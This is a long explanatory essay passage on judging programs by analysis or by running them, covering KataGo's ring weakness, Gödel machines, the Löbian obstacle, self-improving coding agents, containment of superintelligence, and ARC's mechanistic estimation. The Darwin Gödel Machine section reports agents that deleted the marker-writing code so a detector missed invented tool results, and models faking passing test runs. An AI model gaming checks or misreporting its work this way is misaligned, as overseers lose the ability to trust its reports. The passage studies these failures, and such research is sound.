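The defences did help. Attackers needed more computing to succeed, and several did much worse when KataGo searched more. After each round of training, KataGo could also beat the attacker it had just faced in more than 95 per cent of games, given enough search. But the training did not carry over to slightly different rings, which a human player would handle just as easily. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources, but that nobody has yet defended a Go program against opponents that adapt.

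Wu told Go Magic that after training on many more examples, KataGo now evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions correctly, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". He thinks the network relies on rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. One rule of thumb for telling whether an eye is genuine is to count how many of the four points diagonal to it the opponent holds. This usually works, but it can fail when the group forms a ring. People learn the exception from a few examples, while the network seems to need examples of nearly every variation, and there are too many to cover.

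KataGo's developers have since released their own transformer networks, which are significantly stronger according to the Go analysis service AI Sensei. Tseng and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to expect that switching to transformers will be enough to remove the weakness.

The rule against early passing is more reliable than any of these defences because it doesn't depend on what the network has learned. It is a few lines of code that apply in every position, so one can predict that KataGo with this rule will never lose by passing too soon, against any opponent. A similar rule to protect ring-shaped groups would have to define exactly when such a group is in danger. Wu's description of the many ways surrounded groups can race to capture one another suggests that this would be very hard.

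## Self-modifying programs, by proof or by trial

People wrote KataGo's rule against early passing and could tell from the code what the rule would do. A program that rewrites its own code needs another way to judge a change. It can prove beforehand that the change is an improvement, or it can make the change and test the result. Researchers have designed both kinds of program, so self-modification is a good case for comparing analysis of a program with running it.

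### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will pay. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss institute IDSIA, named it after Gödel because it reasons about its own code. It has four main parts:

- A problem solver deals with the outside world. It can be any learning method and need not be a good one.
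- A list of axioms describes the hardware, the program's own starting code, what the designers know about the environment, and the reward or cost of everything that happens.
- A proof searcher derives theorems from the axioms.
- A candidate rewrite is a program that would change the code if the machine handed control to it.

The machine's utility, *u*, is the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life. It hands control to the candidate only if the searcher proves a theorem of the form

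*u*(switch at time *t*₁) > *u*(do not switch at time *t*₁)

The moment *t*₁ lies slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time, and the machine first makes sure it can still switch by then.

The right-hand side covers everything the machine might do if it did not switch, including finding a better rewrite later. Suppose switching now would bring an expected reward of 110, and searching longer would bring 115. The theorem is then false, so a machine with true axioms will not prove it, even if the rewrite would improve on the present code. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine never makes a change when waiting would be better, according to its axioms and utility function.

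A proof does not have to calculate either utility. For instance, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to make the change. Schmidhuber also imagines a machine whose initial, general learning method needs a very long set-up phase, in a world where pressing a lever always brings the highest reward. A short proof would be enough to make the machine abandon the set-up and press the lever.

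Even this design relies partly on running programs. One of the machine's instructions reads part of the memory and adds the contents to the proof as a time-stamped theorem. Schmidhuber's reason is that sometimes "the fastest way to determine the output of a program is to run it".

Nobody has built a strong Gödel machine. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a feasible version as elusive until language-model agents arrived, and the best known of those agents do without the proof. One obstacle is the time it takes to search for a proof. Schmidhuber's searcher tries out programs that write proofs, and each extra bit in such a program halves its share of the computing time. A program of 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, gets a share of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the search takes about 10³⁰ times as long as running that program alone. Schmidhuber proves that this factor does not grow with the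 difficulty of the problem, so the method is optimal in theory, but it is far too slow to use in practice. The machine could replace the searcher with a better one, but it would first have to use the slow one to find a proof that justifies the change.

The machine must also ignore any improvement it cannot prove. Schmidhuber thinks this limit should not worry anyone, because if no proof exists, humans "cannot do much either". But engineers constantly improve programs without proving anything, by testing the new version against the old.

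### The Löbian obstacle

A system that relies on proofs faces a different problem when it builds a successor that reasons the same way. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in 2013.

Suppose agent A takes an action only if it can prove from a set of axioms, T, that the action is safe. A considers handing control to B, a faster program that follows the same rule with the same axioms. A must first prove that B's actions will be safe.

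1. A knows that B will take an action only if T proves the action safe.
2. To conclude that the action really is safe, A needs the statement "if T proves this action safe, then it is safe".
3. A can use only T, so T has to prove that statement.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves a statement of this form only if T also proves outright that the action is safe.
5. A therefore has to check each of B's possible actions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building B.

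Replacing "this action is safe" with "0 = 1" makes the theorem less surprising. The statement in step 2 becomes "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which is equivalent to T being consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency.

A could trust B if A had stronger axioms, including one that whatever T proves is true. But B's successor would then need axioms weaker than T, and so on, with each generation reasoning less powerfully than the one before.

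Schmidhuber writes that any proof in favour of a rewrite also covers all the later rewrites that follow from that rewrite. This is true once the machine has such a proof, but the Löbian obstacle may prevent it from finding one when the new code would rely on proofs of its own. A rewrite that only makes a subroutine faster may avoid this obstacle if the machine can prove that the subroutine's outputs stay the same.

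### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped the requirement for proof. They argue that nobody can prove in practice whether most changes to an AI system will help. For example, a tool for running tests might help or hinder a coding agent, depending on the task and on how the agent's language model was trained.

Their system starts with one coding agent, a short program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. The model itself never changes. The system rewrites only the code around it, which determines the model's tools, instructions and working routine. Each round goes as follows:

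1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A second language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes a general improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

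The chance of picking an agent is proportional to

1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

where *α* is the share of tasks it solved and *n* is the number of its working offspring. An agent that solves half the tasks and has nine offspring gets a weight of 0.05. One that solves a fifth of them and has no offspring gets 0.047, almost the same. The system therefore keeps returning to weak agents that nobody has yet tried to improve.

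Zhang and colleagues ran it for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains real faults in Python projects, and Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages. They also ran three versions with one feature removed. In the first, the starting agent made all the changes. In the second, the system kept only the latest working agent, and in the third, it always modified the best agent so far. The starting agent solved 20 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and 14 per cent of the Polyglot tasks.

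| Version | Best agent, SWE-bench | Best agent, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes all changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the biggest difference. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two that scored worse than their parents, at rounds 4 and 56. A system that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded them. The best human-designed open-source agent with results checked by the benchmark's organisers solved 51 per cent of the same tasks.

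The comparison slightly overstates the full system's advantage. Zhang and colleagues estimate that its SWE-bench run cost about 22,000 dollars and took two weeks, while the runs without an archive and with a fixed modifier cost about 10,000 dollars each. Picking the top scorer from many agents also favours agents that got lucky on the test tasks. When Zhang and colleagues tested the best Polyglot agent on the whole benchmark, its score fell from 38 to 30.7 per cent, still more than twice the starting agent's 14.2.

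Some of the gains carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 19 per cent for the starting agent. The agent that evolved on Polyglot helped new models much less, raising the scores of two of them by little more than one percentage point, or about three exercises out of 225.

Nobody predicted which changes would help, but any programmer can read and understand them afterwards. The best SWE-bench agent, for example, can replace an exact piece of text instead of overwriting a whole file, and it tries again if its first solution changes only the tests. In this case, people had to run the system to learn how useful the changes were, but not to understand what they do.

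### A gamed measure and a flawed benchmark

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to stop agents from inventing results. With very long inputs, the language model sometimes wrote out an imaginary test run, including a report that every test had passed. To detect this, they had the agent's code add special markers to the record whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in text the model wrote, the model was imitating tool use.

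One variant got a perfect score after two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, so the detector found nothing and the model could keep inventing results. Another variant legitimately scored 1.67 out of 2, partly by deleting the invented tool use from the output. Zhang and colleagues hid the detector's code from the agents, and saw more cheating when they left it visible. Like Ofria's self-copying programs, which behaved differently in the test environment, the first variant satisfied the measurement without doing what the experimenters wanted.

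The main experiments had the same kind of weakness, because the model that proposed improvements could see SWE-bench's official tests. Zhang and colleagues read the agents' code and found no solutions copied into it.

In February 2026 OpenAI, which had released SWE-bench Verified, published an audit and said that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. It found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also found that, of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. These faults make the absolute scores unreliable, but they affect the comparison with the starting agent less, because both agents used the same language model and faced the same tests. Memorised answers alone cannot explain the rise from 20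 to 50 per cent, although better tools may have helped the model use what it had memorised.

### The successors

Other systems apply the same idea but choose what to change in different ways. The Self-Improving Coding Agent, from the same spring as the Darwin Gödel Machine, always builds on its best version. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), its score on 50 SWE-bench problems rose from 17 to 53 per cent in 15 rounds.

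The Huxley–Gödel Machine, which Schmidhuber helped to design later in 2025, judges an agent by the results of all its descendants as well as its own. Its designers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing how productive each agent's descendants would eventually be is enough to imitate a Gödel machine. The system can only estimate this productivity, by running the descendants it already has. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that it solved 56.7 per cent of 60 SWE-bench tasks, against 53.3 per cent for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50 per cent for the Self-Improving Coding Agent. Those scores correspond to 34, 32 and 30 tasks, and the differences are too small to rank the methods.

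In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave their system more evidence for some of its edits. It still makes some edits after studying a single failure, as the earlier systems do, but makes others after comparing two records, either from one agent that attempted two tasks or from two unrelated agents that attempted the same task. With a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the agent's Polyglot score rose from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent, and the finished agent reached 96.9 per cent with a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Scores this high leave little room to measure further progress on Polyglot.

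Liu and colleagues also used analysis to predict the advantage of comparing records. They model an agent as a set of features, each right or wrong, and assume that a task succeeds only if every feature it needs is right. After one failure, any of those features might be the cause. If two failures share a cause, it must be among the features that both tasks need, so there are fewer candidates and an edit is more likely to change a faulty one. The proof applies to this simplified model, in which features never interfere with one another, so they still had to run the real system to find out how much the comparisons help.

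Zhang and colleagues kept the procedure for choosing parents fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends their system beyond coding and lets an agent also rewrite the part that produces later modifications. Another 2026 system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, evolves the evaluators together with the agents, and AIDE² accepts a rewrite only after an evaluation hidden from the system. All of these systems still depend on running the new code.

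### Rice's theorem and the safety of AI

If nobody can prove that a change improves a system, perhaps nobody can prove that it is safe either. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that this follows from the theory of computation in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021). They prove that no checker can tell, for every program, whether it will harm people. Their proof follows the one for Rice's theorem, with a harmful action in place of doubling a number. They add that, by Rice's theorem, no checker can tell for every program whether it is intelligent.

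To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that such a system could run any program and that its input could be as complex as the world. They define containment as blocking the system when it would do harm and allowing it to act otherwise. A guard that blocks every action it cannot prove harmless fails the second half of this definition, because it also blocks some harmless actions, but it lets no harm through if its proofs are right. The theorem does not rule out such a guard and implies only that it will sometimes be too strict.

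Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that a checker would have to simulate the program. That isn't true in general, because researchers proved that the five-state Turing machine Skelet #1 enters a loop that no computer could reach by running it. In 2016, Alfonseca and colleagues cited about 40 five-state machines that nobody had proved would halt or run forever, and reasoned that a superintelligent program must be harder to inspect than such small ones. Researchers have since settled all the five-state machines. Antihydra remains undecided, but size is a poor guide to difficulty when people can choose how to write the program.

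Melo and colleagues base their reply on this choice. They advise developers to start from components that have a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, rather than build an arbitrary system and then look for a proof. For example, a network with a fixed number of layers always stops because each layer does. For agents that run in a loop, they propose a counter that forces the system into one of about 32 final states, few enough for specialists to examine each one.

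Unlike stopping, however, many properties can be lost when programs are combined. For example, one program may show private files only to their owner, while another publishes whatever it receives. Each is harmless alone, but if the first sends its output to the second, the files are published. Melo and colleagues' method therefore needs a separate proof for every way of combining the parts. Nobody knows whether the method can produce a system with broad intelligence.

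### What a proof costs

The operating-system kernel seL4 shows how much work proofs about programs can take. A kernel is the central program that shares out a computer's memory and processor. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a computer-checked proof that seL4's code does what its specification requires. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof has about 200,000 lines. The proof took about 20 person-years, or roughly half a working day per line of C, including 9 person-years spent on reusable tools and methods. The proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler and about 600 lines of lower-level code were correct.

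At that rate, proving properties of 80 successive agents would take far longer than the two weeks the Darwin Gödel Machine took to write and test them. But the figures date from when people wrote such proofs by hand. Language models now write formal proofs, as the Gemini system did for eleven busy beaver machines, so such proofs should come to need much less human labour.

Writing the specification may still be difficult. The seL4 specification is about 4,900 lines, more than half the length of the C code, even though a kernel has a limited job that its designers understood thoroughly. Von Neumann suspected that describing what a complicated machine does might take more than describing the machine itself. seL4 does not confirm this, because its specification is still shorter than its code.

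### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending proofs from a system's code to its effects on the world. This requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs change its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that, if the world model is accurate, the system meets the specification. The specification can be limited to a single field of use, so it does not have to express everything people value.

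Critics doubt that this can work for open-ended tasks. Alfonseca and colleagues had already objected that formal verification suits restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, while people want superintelligent machines for problems like epidemics and climate change, which allow no such restrictions. Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects more specifically to one proposed use of proofs, a DNA synthesiser that provably never makes anything dangerous. Dickson argues that such a proof would require a model of what an arbitrary sequence does inside a human body, which nobody has.

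The objection is strong for tasks of that kind, but a task can be open-ended in its methods and still have an exact test of success. A proof checker such as Lean accepts any valid proof of a given theorem, including one that nobody could have foreseen, so a specification covers the whole task. No comparable test exists for curing a disease without doing anything that people would object to, because a specification can forbid only the effects that someone has thought of.

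Self-improving coding agents need both proof and testing. Engineers could in principle prove that the sealed environment where the Darwin Gödel Machine runs its agents blocks all internet access, whatever code the agents write. But nobody has a formal definition of a better programmer, so engineers would still have to measure improvement with tests, which later variants may learn to pass without programming better.

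## Estimating a neural network's outputs from its weights

Most tests of AI systems sample some inputs and rely on the assumption that untested inputs would give similar results. In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, showed that they could estimate the average output of one kind of neural network from its weights, without running it and with less computation than sampling (*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*). They call such an estimate *mechanistic* because it comes from working out what the weights do to the inputs.

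The network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with *n* neurons in each layer. Each neuron takes a weighted sum *z* of the previous layer's outputs, using its own weights, and outputs max(*z*, 0), which is *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. This function is called ReLU. The inputs are drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weights are also random, as they are before training, but the estimator is given them and must approximate the average output of that particular network.

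### From one neuron to many layers

We can calculate the average output of a first-layer neuron without samples. A weighted sum of Gaussian inputs is itself Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, where σ² is the sum of the squared weights. Half the time the sum is negative and the neuron outputs 0. Otherwise its output averages σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ, so the overall average is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. For a neuron with weights of 3 and 4, σ is 5 and the average output is 1.99. Ten thousand random runs would estimate this average with a typical error of 0.03.

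The second layer's outputs are harder to estimate because its inputs are not Gaussian. Suppose another first-layer neuron has weights of 4 and −3. Its total also has a spread of 5 and is independent of the first neuron's. A neuron in the second layer subtracts this neuron's output from the first neuron's. The difference has a mean of 0 and a spread of 4.13, so if it were Gaussian, the second-layer neuron's average output would be 1.65. The true average is 1.41. The estimate is 17 per cent too high because the difference is not Gaussian. For instance, it is exactly 0 a quarter of the time, when both first-layer outputs are 0.

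When a neuron adds up 256 outputs instead of two, the distribution of its total is much closer to a bell curve, or Gaussian, so the method suits wide networks. Wu and colleagues describe the remaining deviations with numbers called *cumulants*. Cumulants of third order and above are all zero for a Gaussian, so they act as a series of corrections to it.

| Order | What the cumulants describe | Different values for 256 neurons |
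|---|---|---|
| 1 | Averages | 256 |
| 2 | Spreads, and how pairs of neurons vary together | 32,896 |
| 3 | Lopsidedness, and patterns among three neurons | 2.8 million |
| 4 | How heavy the tails are, and patterns among four | 183 million |

The method, *cumulant propagation*, goes through the network one layer at a time:

1. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has a variance of 1, and all the other cumulants are 0.
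2. It calculates the cumulants of the weighted sums. This step adds no error, because the cumulants of a sum follow exactly from those of its terms.
3. It estimates the cumulants after the ReLU. If it tracks only the first two orders, it treats the sums as Gaussian and works out each neuron's new average and variance much as above. It multiplies the covariance of two neurons by the probability that the first is positive and by the probability that the second is.
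4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches the output, then returns the estimated average.

ARC described the basic idea in 2022, but how well it works depends on details such as where the covariance shortcut in step 3 is used. The shortcut works well for the covariance of two different neurons, which are nearly independent in a wide network, but poorly for the variance of a single neuron. When Wu and colleagues used such approximations for both, making the network wider no longer reduced the error.

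### Better than sampling, within limits

Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to get an error of about ε, and each run takes about *n*² multiplications per layer, so the total computation grows as *n*²/ε². For a network of width 256 with four hidden layers, an error of one thousandth of the output's usual spread takes a million runs and about 330 billion multiplications. Wu and colleagues prove that the computation their best method needs grows only as *n*/ε². The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and an error no larger than about 1/*n*. It also covers only polynomial activation functions. ReLU is not a polynomial, so the evidence for ReLU comes from experiments.

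They tested the method on networks of width 256 and compared its estimates with averages over 17 billion samples. With two hidden layers, it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000. With four layers, the factor was between 10 and 100 for most settings, and in some cases the method matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With eight layers, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling.

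The method's advantage over sampling was greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer so that it output 1 if a neuron's total exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which made the average output the probability of exceeding 3. They allowed the method about as much arithmetic as 5,695 sample runs. An event with a chance of one in 570,000 has only a 1 per cent chance of occurring in that many runs, so sampling would usually estimate its probability as zero. The method's typical error at probabilities that low was still under 30 per cent, because it estimates the shape of the whole distribution, including the tail.

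The method's main weakness is that its error grows with the number of layers, while the error of sampling does not. Nobody knows whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep random networks, or on narrow ones when the required error is very small. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also reports that the programs often take longer to run than sampling, even though they do less arithmetic, because nobody has seriously tried to make them fast.

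### An open contest

*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, June 2026) invited others to improve on the method in a contest. Entrants get the weights of random networks and a fixed limit on arithmetic, and the entrant with the smallest error wins. AIcrowd, the company that hosts the contest, allows any method, including sampling.

Sampling did better than ARC had hoped in Phase 1, where the networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, with the winners due a month later.

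*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) surveys the published entries. A participant compiled it with the help of a language model, nobody has reviewed it, and many high scorers never explained their methods. One team's improved version of cumulant propagation had 77 per cent less squared error at layer 32 than ARC's third-order version, but still about eight times as much as the best sampling design. Another participant tested how good a method based on averages and covariances could get by replacing the estimates at every layer with the true values. Even then, the method would have come only about fifth.

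The successful samplers ran the network, but they used analysis to choose their inputs and to decide how much of the network to leave out. Doubling an input to these networks doubles the output, so in effect only the input's direction matters. Several teams therefore replaced random inputs with 66,048 directions spread very evenly in space. Many also did a short trial run to find neurons that were always off, and skipped them afterwards.

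In his own tests, described in *predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry found that wider networks have to be deeper before sampling overtakes the formulas. This happened at about 24 layers for width 64 and more than 48 for width 1,024. The result fits ARC's theory and suggests that Phase 2 is a fairer test of it.

### Trained networks

The results so far are for networks with random weights, but people want to predict trained networks. Cumulant propagation works on random networks because low-order cumulants capture most of what happens in them. Training can make particular high-order patterns important, and the method discards those. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a procedure that, after every small change to the weights during training, updates a record of the patterns the estimator needs to track.

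The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made only partial progress on this step. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes work on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second set of weights is trained. The researchers had found a way to record the patterns that training creates, but not an efficient way to calculate the average from them in every case. Wu and colleagues used cumulant propagation to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect that the estimates got worse as the network became less random.

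Estimating outputs from weights is meant to measure rare failures. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to estimate from the weights how often a model would do something catastrophic, then train the model to make that estimate small. Ordinary training can't do this if the catastrophe never appears among the samples. An AI that behaved well only while being tested would also pass any test based on samples.

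### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures more broadly that every network architecture has a mechanistic estimator that is at least as accurate as sampling and takes no longer. *Competing with sampling* calls this the *matching sampling principle*. The estimator receives the network's weights and an explanation of their structure, which can be at most proportional in length to the weights. So that the explanation can't simply contain the answer, ARC requires the estimator to answer a range of randomly chosen questions about the network.

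Knowing a program's structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare output. Suppose a program sounds an alarm only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see the alarm. If the explanation establishes that the conditions are independent, one can estimate each probability separately and multiply them, which takes about three million samples in total.

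ARC's mechanistic estimator may run the network on particular inputs as a step in a deduction, but it may not extrapolate from the results to other inputs. Suppose there is some reason to expect a function of *n* bits to average 0, but it outputs 1 on each of the hundred inputs tried. Sampling would put the average near 1. ARC's estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because the runs show the outputs for only those hundred inputs, and there is no reason yet to think that the others resemble them. Winer sums up the rule as never assuming that unseen behaviour looks like the behaviour one has seen, whether of the whole network or of any part of it.

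This makes the principle more plausible than it sounds. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs a 1 for 49 per cent of inputs, and its output depends only on the first ten bits. There may be no reason why the figure is 49 rather than 50. But the explanation can state that only those ten bits matter, and the estimator can then run the circuit on all 1,024 combinations of them to get the exact answer.

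The broadest version of the principle applies to universal Turing machines. It requires a single estimator that can handle every possible program, given an explanation at most proportional in length to the program. Such an estimator would cover every other case, since a program can imitate any network. ARC stops each program after a million steps, so the halting problem does not arise. The estimator only has to predict a program's average output over random inputs. For a program that runs Rule 30 from a random starting row and reports the color of one cell, it would be enough to work out that the cell is black half the time.

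Wu and colleagues admit that the conjecture is bold. It implies that people could estimate how often one chess-playing network would beat another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules and each network's strengths and weaknesses. Elo ratings give the same forecast, but only by extrapolating from games.

The principle's weak point is the word "mechanistic", which Winer concedes has no clear definition. Without that word the principle would be trivial, because sampling itself matches sampling. ARC had hoped to replace the word with something exact by conjecturing that mechanistic estimators can always do slightly better than sampling. Sampling's squared error after *N* runs shrinks as 1/*N*, so the sum of these errors over all *N* grows without limit. The stronger conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always keeps the corresponding sum finite. In December 2026, Hilton,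 Brownlie and colleagues announced a counterexample in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*. An internal OpenAI model had found it, and they had checked it in Lean. It strictly refutes only a closely related conjecture, but it makes the main one very likely false.

Hilton and colleagues consider this only slight evidence against the matching sampling principle, since it is easier to match sampling than to beat it. That seems reasonable, but the failure leaves the principle without an exact statement, so nobody can yet prove or refute it.

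### Coincidences that need a reason

In 2025, Eric Neyman presented ARC's *computational no-coincidence conjecture*, a related and precisely stated conjecture about circuits. It builds on an idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who has suggested that when an outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

A reversible circuit on 3*n* bits gives a different 3*n*-bit output for every input. The question is whether any input ending in *n* zeros produces an output that also ends in *n* zeros. For *n* = 10, there are 1,048,576 such inputs. If the circuit behaved randomly, each would have a one in 1,024 chance of producing such an output, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none would is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵, so if none does, something about the circuit's structure must be responsible.

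The conjecture is that some fast checking program meets two conditions. For every circuit with this property, it accepts at least one explanation of the property whose length is at most a fixed power of the circuit's size. For at least 99 per cent of random circuits, it rejects every possible explanation. An accepted explanation need not be a proof, because the checker may wrongly accept explanations for a few circuits that lack the property. The conjecture also does not guarantee that anyone can find the explanation.

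Refuting the conjecture would be very hard because it would resolve NP versus coNP, a famous open problem. If every statement of the form "no input does this" had a short proof, the checker could be given that proof, so a refutation would show that some of these statements have no short proof. In 2025, John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson proposed using wide random neural networks in place of circuits. The outputs of these networks for different inputs have to be nearly independent, and Dunbar and Aaronson proved that this requires an activation function that averages zero for Gaussian inputs. ReLU averages 0.4, so it meets this condition only after that average is subtracted.

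### Proofs about small trained networks

Other researchers have obtained guarantees about trained networks, but only for tiny networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to find the largest number in a short list, and aimed to prove that a given network is right on at least a certain share of all lists.

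The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible list, which gives its exact accuracy. There are about 16.8 million lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. With twenty numbers there would be about 10³⁶, so a proof would have to be shorter and rely on an account of how the network works. These transformers attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to into the output. One can check both facts in the weights, then work out how much the remaining irregularities could change the answer in the worst case, for large groups of lists at once.

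Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing such proofs on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy, because they had to allow for worst cases that never occur. Shorter proofs also seemed to require more understanding of the network's mechanism, and the guaranteed accuracy was closer to the actual accuracy when the account of the mechanism described the weights more faithfully. In this setting, a proof's length and the accuracy it guarantees together roughly measure how well people understand the network.

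The main obstacle was "structureless errors", which are what remains after an explanation has accounted for the main pattern in a set of weights, and which look like noise. A proof must assume that these errors add up in the worst possible way. If 256 errors of size 1 all have the same sign, they add up to 256, while errors with random signs typically add up to about 16. The gap grows when errors pass through several layers. A mechanistic estimate avoids the problem by treating errors as independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. It can therefore be much tighter than the bound from a proof, but it guarantees nothing about a network whose errors do line up.

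### Explanations that nobody can read

Gross and colleagues started from a two-sentence explanation that a person can follow. ARC does not expect large networks to have such simple explanations. Its researchers write that an explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, but only the estimator would have to use it.

Dyson's law concerns systems simple enough to be understandable, presumably to people. If ARC's plan worked, engineers would understand the estimator and know how often a network would fail, but they might have no idea how the network does its job. The law would still hold, but Dyson would be wrong to conclude that people must take true AI on faith, at least for failures that somebody has defined.

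Efforts to find readable explanations have had mixed results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has shifted from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to narrower practical problems. But Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire estimates that about 70 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, have one main meaning. In 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replies that it will be hard to guarantee that such a picture is complete, since a neuron that detects pointed objects might also contribute to something quite different. His objection is strong if the aim is to rule out rare failures, because the unexplained part of the network may cause them.

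### Does irreducibility make this hopeless?

Peter Park's 2022 essay *The Limited Upside of Interpretability* argues that an advanced AI's behaviour may be computationally irreducible, in which case studying its internals could not replace running it.

This is a serious objection to predicting each output exactly, but it has much less force against ARC's goal of estimating averages and probabilities. These can be easy to work out even when individual outcomes are not, as with Rule 30. In Wu and colleagues' networks, finding the output for one particular input still means doing the multiplications, but the average over all inputs can be estimated from the weights with less computation. If some part of a network has no structure to exploit, the matching sampling principle requires only that the estimator do as well there as sampling would.

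The objection could still be right about trained networks. Averages are not always easy to estimate, and the success with random networks depends on their weights being random. ARC expects even random recurrent networks, which use the same weights at every step, to be much harder than MLPs, because recurrent networks can carry out any computation.

An average also depends on which inputs it covers. For example, an accurate estimate of how often KataGo wins ordinary games would not have revealed the ring attack. The inputs in Wu and colleagues' experiments follow a formula, but what people type into a chatbot does not, and Winer lists handling such inputs among the problems ARC still has to solve.

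## Large language models, forecast before training and tested afterwards

Researchers can estimate a network's behaviour from its weights only after training, which is long and expensive for a language model. Developers would like to know beforehand what the training run will produce. Their best method is to train much smaller models in the same way, measure them and extrapolate.

### Scaling laws

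Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Its *loss* on a test text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A probability of one half contributes 0.69 and one tenth contributes 2.30, so a lower loss means better predictions.

As developers spend more computing on training, the loss falls along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law:

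L(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

Here *C* is the amount of computing, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants that researchers fit to measurements. Since *b* is negative, the first term shrinks as *C* grows. The constant *c* is the loss that no amount of computing removes, because nobody can predict every next word with certainty.

Some invented figures illustrate the method. Suppose a developer trains three small models, each with ten times as much computing as the one before.

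| Computing (smallest model = 1) | Loss | Fall from the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | – |
| 10 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 2.60 | 0.40 |

The second fall is 0.8 times the first. If the formula holds, each further tenfold increase in computing multiplies the fall by 0.8 again, so the next four falls are 0.32, 0.26, 0.20 and 0.16. A model with 10,000 times as much computing as the largest of the three should therefore have a loss of about 1.66. Even with unlimited computing, the loss would fall by only 1.60 from the largest model's, to 1.00. So *c* is 1.00, and the full curve is 2.5*C*^(−0.0969) + 1.

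The forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the third model's loss were 2.62 instead of 2.60, the same calculation would predict 1.82 for the large model. Developers therefore need to train many small models, and to train them consistently.

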